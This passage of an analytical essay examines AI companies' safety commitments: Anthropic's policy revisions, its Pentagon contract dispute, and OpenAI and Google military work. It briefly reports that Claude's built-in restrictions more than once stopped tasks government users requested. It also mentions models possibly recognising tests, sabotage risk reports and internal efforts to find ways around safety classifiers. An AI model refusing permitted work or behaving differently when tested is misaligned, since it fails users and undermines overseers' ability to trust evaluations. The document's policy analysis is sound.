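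Anthropic's promise to pause at first allowed an exception only to protect people from a disaster. The second version allowed one if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without the required safeguards. At least one serious competitor was always likely to lag behind on safeguards, so the second exception could have excused Anthropic at almost any threshold. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

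### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause training or release | No general promise to pause |
| Current ASL-3 protections | Required, subject to the escape clause | Promised whatever competitors do |
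| Security against theft by governments | Expected at higher thresholds, though never fully defined | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, starting when a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | No such promise, and the first threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Regular reporting | Mainly reports on particular models | A Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones every three to six months |
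| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements tied to safety levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Better safeguards at a competitor | No promise | A "significant effort" to match them if the cost is comparable |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its argument relies heavily on the risk other companies are creating anyway, the board and an internal trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if Anthropic has both removed important information from the public version and has a model that is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could double the pace of AI progress.

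Anthropic kept part of the pause commitment in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument for its safety, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic can't yet match them.

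The second condition is hard to satisfy. If there are five such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8⁵). Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one, and most companies reveal little about their unreleased models.

Version 3.0 also reverses the burden of proof. Previously, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it could point to a careless competitor. Now, unless it has a clear lead, it has to raise them only if it finds that all its closest competitors are careful. Most of the time it can't tell what competitors are doing, and in those cases the new rule lets it go ahead without raising its safeguards, whereas the old one would have stopped it from lowering them.

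Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which was already true and doesn't commit it to anything. Version 3.2 gave the internal trust more say over outside reviews. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. A model used to meet the threshold if it could "significantly" help a capable team, but now it must be able to do the work of one of the world's few leading specialists. That seems harder to meet, although the new threshold also covers somewhat less deadly weapons.

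In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, Anthropic still writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) listed this version as current on 2 December.

### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence the industry.

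This argument depends on how much a careful company restrains its competitors. In an invented example, suppose the company's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 4, for a total of 5. If the company pauses and its competitors' models still add 4, the total falls to 4. But if the company's research and example have been restraining its competitors, who would otherwise add 6 points, then a pause long enough to end that influence raises the total from 5 to 6.

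The argument can be sound only if the benefit of the company's influence on others outweighs the risk the company itself adds. Nobody has measured either, and the company has strong commercial reasons to overestimate its influence.

When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose about 7%, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is evidence against the idea that any unilateral delay is commercially ruinous. It is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and investors might react very differently to a two-year pause.

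The version 2.0 escape clause already dealt with the collective action problem by letting Anthropic proceed if a competitor had gone ahead, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now prepared to cross a dangerous threshold first. Competition is a weaker reason for going first than for not wanting to be the only company that waits.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause, but decided against it. Staff had to know which safeguards to work on, and he thought they were spending effort on requirements the company could not meet in time. Williams and Freund add that relying on the clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. That's a fair objection to the old policy, but Anthropic can still make the same argument in a Risk Report, and the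 main new protection is that its board and trust have to approve it.

Anthropic also argued that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the protection the old policy seemed to demand within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

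Anthropic could have kept its promise, unlike the builder who can't finish the kitchen by June. The old policy only required the company to stop until the safeguard existed, not to build an impossible one. The promise failed because Anthropic decided that stopping would be a mistake and was no longer motivated to do it.

### The incentive to look away

Karnofsky's other main reason concerned honesty. He worried that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's assessments of risk. The company judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and at the higher thresholds a "yes" could have meant stopping work for years, which gave it an incentive to answer "no".

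Unclear evidence about the risk added to the pressure. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial with human participants, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive.

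Something similar happened just before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level AI researcher's job. It acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was dealing honestly with a hard question or avoiding an expensive answer, which is a serious flaw in a test the company marks itself.

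But developers do sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The declaration obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs.

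That is a substantial cost, but OpenAI could pay it and still release the model. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in 2025 was also expensive but affordable. Neither company's declaration would have stopped its work indefinitely. Karnofsky's worry therefore looks reasonable for thresholds with ruinous consequences, but less so for those that only cost money.

Removing the pause may not have been the best remedy, since outsiders could have run the test instead. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations yet existed to review its reports, and that it was treating outside review as an experiment. But it could have kept the pause and made a gradual transfer of the test to outsiders part of the policy. Version 3.0 also leaves some of the old incentive in place, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is "highly capable", and deciding that it is can trigger compulsory outside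 review and the remaining promises to delay.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic always said it would revise the policy. Critics reply that abandoning the promise to stop is very different from revising a safeguard.

Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic employees told people. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic in the AI safety community, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic staff told him that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it bound the company in advance against later temptation. Mowshowitz also reproduces an old exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and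 that he never claimed Anthropic wouldn't move them.

Private conversations are hard to check, and the old exchange allows either reading. The best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0. He wrote that the original text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than was justified. He called this poor judgement and accepted some of the blame. He also said that Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 before joining Anthropic, had been consistent, always discussing escape clauses and treating regulation as the real goal.

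Other critics go further and argue that many people relied on the promise, even when making career decisions. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples of this. Thomas thinks the policy played some part in recruitment, though less than an earlier impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capability. However many people relied on it, the promise was useful to the company, because its staff could cite it when people accused the company of joining a dangerous race. It therefore seems fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise, even if its lawyers could show that the text allowed the change. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic had joined, to hold back models that are too risky.

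The penalty (P) for dropping the promise seems to have been small. Anthropic lost the trust of some people who had defended it, and newspapers reported that it had retreated, but its revenue kept growing rapidly. Everyone could see that the promise was gone, so the chance of getting caught (q) was effectively 1, but P was too small to matter compared with what Anthropic expected to lose from a long pause.

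Even so, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its rule. Williams and Freund agree with him. They disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerously risky model, but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

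Their argument is persuasive about what regulators need to know. A regulator who wrongly believes that a company will stop itself may not prepare a law, so an honest withdrawal is useful. But a doubtful promise can still do some good. If there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would have paused at a dangerous threshold, dropping the promise gave up that chance. Dropping it also made it easier for other companies to weaken their own policies, which worries Williams and Freund too. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was concerned that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

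Williams and Freund placed much of their hope in the new reporting, which has already produced one awkward disclosure. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). It also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Classifiers are among the protections that Anthropic promises in version 3.0 to maintain whatever competitors do, so the new reporting exposed a failure in one of the few areas where the company still makes an unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the limits of its own argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

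The Roadmap has a better record so far, but Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. By April it had met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than making them succeed. Another goal was to build a method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would do this by January 2027, but it reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished in October 2026. Goals like this can drive real work, but they can't replace a pause, because Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

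### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers also made their promises depend on what competitors did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

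Google DeepMind left itself more discretion in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It did not specify what a competitor would have to do to affect that decision, or how it would announce that it was not adopting a safeguard.

OpenAI's clause was the easiest of the three to check because a competitor's release is a public event, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause required only a prediction that a competitor was about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI would still have judged for itself whether its conditions were met. The wording may also change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should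 have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain advanced training runs. This requirement could become a stronger if-then commitment, provided someone has the power to stop a run when the documents are inadequate.

Clauses like these can lead one company after another to lower its safeguards. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, a second may lower its safeguards in response, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow this down, but Google DeepMind's wording contained no such limit.

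### Why some promises survive

The unconditional promises in version 3.0 mostly cover things Anthropic was already doing. It had built the ASL-3 protections, customers had got used to them, and keeping them was far less burdensome than pausing. The promises it dropped were about future safeguards that had become much more burdensome than any penalty for breaking those promises. A written promise is therefore more likely to last if it requires a series of manageable steps than if it requires nothing at first and then one drastic step.

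A short, fixed delay is one such step. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, while its chief executive wants a general rule of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is not much time to find a subtle fault, but someone with access to the company's records can check whether it waited the full 14 days. A company is also less likely to rewrite its policy to avoid a two-week delay than a two-year one.

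A promise is also weaker if the company can change it quickly. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of its policy after consulting the internal trust, and the company need not publish it before the day it takes effect. Suppose that releasing a model without a required safeguard would earn an extra $100 million a month for six months, until competitors caught up. If the company can change its policy today, it gains $600 million (G). If any weakening takes effect only after four months' notice, the company gets only two months of extra earnings, and G falls to $200 million. If the expected penalty is $300 million, the promise would fail without the notice period but hold with it.

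A notice period also gives employees, customers and regulators time to object. It works only if the company can't abolish it, so somebody else has to hold that power through a contract, a law or an independent board.

The wording of an escape clause can help too. The clause could require a company to convince an outside body, before acting, that a named competitor has already released a comparable model without the safeguard. The exception would lapse after a fixed time unless the company made its case again. This would let a careful developer respond to a real emergency without letting it decide, alone and in private, that there is one.

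In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He may well mean it, but this if-then commitment depends on the company's belief and specifies no test, so nobody outside the company could tell when the condition had been met.

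Mowshowitz now trusts a stand that an AI company takes today more than one it says it will take later. His example is Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon, which came the same month the company dropped its promise to pause.

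## Refusing work for a customer

A caterer's statement that she would never serve unsafe food is weak evidence of her commitment to safety. It is much stronger evidence if she turns down a $20,000 wedding because the couple insist on a dish that could make their guests ill. She loses the money immediately, and another caterer may soon take the job.

A company that refuses work gives similar evidence. Outsiders can see how it acts when tempted, rather than having to guess. The customer knows about the refusal, and competitors often do too. A refusal is also hard to fake, because the company gives up the revenue.

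Refusing a contract also gives a rough measure of a company's commitment. If a company turns down a contract that would have earned it $50 million in profit, its principles and any benefit it expects from refusing must together be worth at least $50 million to it. The refusal is much weaker evidence that the company would turn down $5 billion.

### When a refusal proves little

A company gives up little by refusing work it didn't want or was unlikely to get. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, but added that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. Google may have meant what it said about its principles, but if it was unlikely to win, it gave up little by withdrawing.

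Refusing one customer can also please a more important one. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a large sum for a young company, though the figure comes from Anthropic itself. But the decision probably pleased the American government, which was both a customer and a potential regulator, so it's hard to tell how much Anthropic expected to lose overall. Good publicity can also offset a loss.

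An institution that refuses work for a customer may only be holding out for more money, so a refusal that has lasted a year gives outsiders better evidence of commitment than a newly announced one.

Companies also choose which refusals to talk about. A firm that turned down one surveillance contract and accepted ten others would readily discuss the one it refused, and customers rarely publish the names of suppliers that refused them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is unusually informative partly because lawsuits have made the two sides' emails public.

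### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

Anthropic was willing to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, some kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei also lists operational planning and simulation.

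In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI developers for similar terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred customers from using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without human involvement).

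Anthropic gives different reasons for its two exceptions, which affects how long each is likely to last. It opposes mass domestic surveillance on principle, and its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's models aren't reliable enough. Amodei writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. Anthropic could therefore agree to power autonomous weapons later without breaking its word, but outsiders would have to judge whether it did so because the models had improved enough or because the contract had become too tempting.

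### The deadline of 27 February

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. Anthropic says no American company had publicly received this designation before. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

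Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws.

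The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Spread evenly over two years, it came to at most $25 million a quarter, less than 2% of the $1.4 billion the company earned in the third quarter of 2025. The far larger risk was the designation, which Hegseth had explicitly threatened two days before Amodei refused. Amodei may have expected Hegseth to back down or a judge to overrule him, but refusing was still a serious gamble for a company preparing to go public.

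Anthropic told the California court that, if all the restrictions stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September, the company said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

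Anthropic made these claims while asking judges for help, so it had reason to emphasise the damage. A preliminary injunction suspended many of the restrictions on 26 March, less than a month after they began. In April a different court described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly, although it might have grown faster without the dispute. Nobody outside the company can reliably estimate the loss. But the relevant loss for judging its intentions is the one it expected on 26 February, which must have included some chance of a disaster.

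Anthropic has also kept to its refusal, and was still defending both exceptions in court more than seven months later. But the refusal is good evidence only about those two uses of Claude. In the same week that it refused, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause when its safeguards weren't ready, so its firmness towards the Pentagon did not extend to its own training of new models.

### Two laws and two rulings

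Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit), by 2-1 |
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
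| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system | Any person may sabotage or "manipulate" a system |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, the Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She thought their behaviour showed they did not really fear sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here". In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos,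 a new Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

The government had also retreated from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door while the military was using it. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

The appeals court ruled under the broader 2018 law. Its majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), so a supplier with good intentions can still be a supply chain risk. The ruling depended largely on the word "manipulate", which the majority took to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whether or not there is bad faith. Under that reading, a supplier that openly limits what its product will do can count as manipulating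 it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Her reading seems closer to what most people would understand by a supply chain risk, but the majority's reading binds Anthropic for now.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September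 that about 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

### The government's case

Suppose an officer is using an AI model to sort reports of incoming drones, and the model stops because it wrongly classifies the task as forbidden. People could die while she looks for another tool. The appeals court warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

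The government could point to some real events. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the opinion that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Michael stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

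The Pentagon also needs new versions of Claude, because an old one soon falls behind. Anthropic can't alter a model the military is already running, but it trains the next one and decides how that model will behave. The Pentagon could catch some problems by testing each version before using it, but no test covers every situation in a war. A buyer that distrusts a supplier may also reasonably not want to depend on it for years.

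The government's other argument is about who should decide. Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and within those limits the president and his officials answer to voters, who cannot remove Anthropic's board. The majority said that balancing the risks of a new technology was a job for the president and the Secretary of War. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Readers who approve of Anthropic's two exceptions might consider how they would view a supplier with different politics that refused, for example, to let its software help defend an ally.

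Anthropic answers that it never sought a say in particular operations. Amodei writes that the military makes military decisions and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad categories of use. Before the Pentagon acted, he had also told it that Anthropic had no objection to the operation the company's executive had asked about. He argues that some surveillance practices, such as buying personal data in bulk, are legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. A powerful model could combine scattered records of people's movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

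Anthropic addressed the danger of sudden failure by offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep providing the company's models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the change took. Claude's role may also have been more limited than the talk of failing operations suggests. Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

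The government's argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, which Anthropic and Lin both accept it may do. It is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth first ordered. The appeals court did defend a broad exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, because checking each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive. The government has the better general principle on who should decide, but "all lawful uses" also covers uses that no legislature has considered. Ideally, Congress would settle the question of surveillance so that neither a company nor a department had to.

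Which side is right doesn't matter much for judging Anthropic's commitment. When people make sacrifices for a principle, that is evidence they hold it, even if the principle is mistaken.

The ruling may make future refusals rarer. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar concern for government contractors generally, though CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court. If a company can lose a large part of its other business by refusing one contract term, a refusal becomes stronger evidence of principle, but fewer companies will refuse. Accepting the government's terms would then be weaker evidence that a supplier has no objection to them.

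### If a rival takes the work

Sam Altman announced on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The obvious objection to Anthropic's refusal is that it achieved nothing, because the military would still get its AI from a company more willing to compromise.

OpenAI says it kept similar limits. OpenAI (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The company also claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier deal for classified work, including Anthropic's.

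The contract wording quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is less reassuring. It permits the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. This is very close to the phrase Anthropic rejected, and it seems to allow the same analysis of purchased data. After heavy criticism, Altman said in early March that the company was adding explicit language against deliberately using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

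OpenAI relies more on technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates its own safety systems, including classifiers. It says this will let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Lin found that Anthropic's two restrictions, by contrast, were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude.

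So it isn't obvious that the replacement was worse. Anthropic's rule was firmer, but OpenAI may have a better chance of catching a violation. Still, a cloud system can send a list of targets to a weapon somewhere else, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI's classifiers detect or how the company responds. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the red lines would hold. Amodei was harsher in a leaked message to his staff, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the message's tone. OpenAI may also have less freedom to act than it had in March. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approves. It is unclear whether a stricter classifier would count as a modification.

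Anthropic's refusal has probably done only a little to keep AI out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work away from Anthropic, which gave Congress and the public some time to consider the issue. The dispute also drew public attention to the two uses, so OpenAI would have found it harder to sign a contract without mentioning them. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. But the government can still look for a third supplier if it dislikes OpenAI's limits.

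A refusal has more effect when the customer has few alternatives. Until recently, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified systems, so Anthropic had more influence in February than it is likely to have again. If the main developers had all insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or use weaker models. But each developer could win the contract by giving way first.

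The objection does much less to weaken the refusal as evidence of commitment. A company that expects a rival to take the work knows that it will suffer the loss without preventing the harm. A purely self-interested company would have little reason to refuse, unless it hoped to profit from the publicity.

### Google and Project Maven

Google faced a similar decision in 2018. It was helping with Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started the year before to use AI to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. When Google's staff found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter demanding that the company leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A few days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke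 international norms.

The first contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million, but leaked company emails suggested the work might grow to $250 million a year. Giving up the work was a real loss, but one the company could afford, since its annual revenue was more than $130 billion.

After Google left Project Maven, other contractors took over the work, most prominently the data-analysis company Palantir, and Maven grew into one of the military's main AI systems. Google's departure satisfied the people who wanted it out of the project, but others had hoped to stop the Pentagon from using AI to find targets, and that use continued.

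In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that competition for leadership in AI was intensifying, that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model available on GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform.

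The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years, much longer than most promises about AI, so it was not empty. But it existed only in a policy that Google could change at any time. By 2025, the market for military AI was far bigger and Google's competitors were entering it, so Google had more to gain from breaking the pledge. The penalty for breaking it, which had come mainly from Google's own staff, had probably fallen.

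Anthropic's position is different in one useful respect. Its exceptions were terms in agreements with the customer, so it could not quietly drop them by editing a web page, and the Pentagon would have known immediately if it gave way. Anthropic could still agree to different terms in its next contract. If Google's experience is any guide, its commitment will really be tested when the public has forgotten the dispute and the work is worth several times as much.

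### When employees refuse

The staff who opposed Project Maven could change Google's decision because they were expensive to replace. In 2018 there were few experienced AI engineers, and competitors were eager to hire them. Someone who resigns over a project and gives up a large salary is also probably sincere, and often knows more about the work than any outsider.

Employees can press their company to refuse work only if they know about it, and most of Google's staff learned about Project Maven months after it began. Classified work is harder to find out about, because the few people who know the details can't discuss them with colleagues.

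Whether a refusal works also depends on whether the company is afraid to lose the workers. In April 2024 Google dismissed about fifty workers after protests over Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. The protesters were a small fraction of the workforce, and large technology companies had by then been cutting jobs for more than a year.

Employees may have more success when journalists supply the evidence. Microsoft staff had campaigned for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated and, in September, cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its president,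 Brad Smith, credited the newspaper's reporting, so it's hard to say how much the protests contributed. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and the unit reportedly planned to move its data to another provider.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 38 employees of major AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting their competitor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited the brief when it found that the government's actions threatened to discourage open debate about AI's dangers. The employees had some influence on the judge, but their own employers kept working with the Pentagon.

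## Who inside an institution can stop the work

The Google employees who opposed Project Maven could sign letters and resign, but they had to persuade an executive to end the contract. A promise to hold back a dangerous AI model likewise depends on someone who has the power to stop the work, hears about the danger in time and is willing to act.

The governance capacity to stop the work has five parts: authority, information, staff and money, procedure, and independence from the people who profit. Regulators need the same five. If any one of them fails, a dangerous release can go ahead. Suppose failures in the five parts are unrelated, and a company's first four parts each work 99% of the time, but its directors stand up to the chief executive only 20% of the time. The company would stop about 19% of dangerous releases. Outsiders should therefore look hardest for an institution's weakest part.

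### The five parts

Authority is the right to stop a training run or a release and have others obey. A company's policies and legal documents usually show who holds this authority and who can reverse the decision, but not whether anyone would use it. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it ever had. The committee's power may be real, but outsiders can't tell without a known case of its use.

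The people with authority also have to hear about bad results before the launch. Test results often reach the board through executives, who have reason to soften them. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT was released, has said that the board learned about the release from Twitter. If Mira Murati's testimony is accurate, a similar failure occurred inside management. An outsider can ask whether directors receive test results directly from the testers, and whether staff can report a problem without going through their manager.

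Testing and monitoring require staff and money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, writing that it had been "sailing against the wind". SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the team's members had either resigned or joined other teams.

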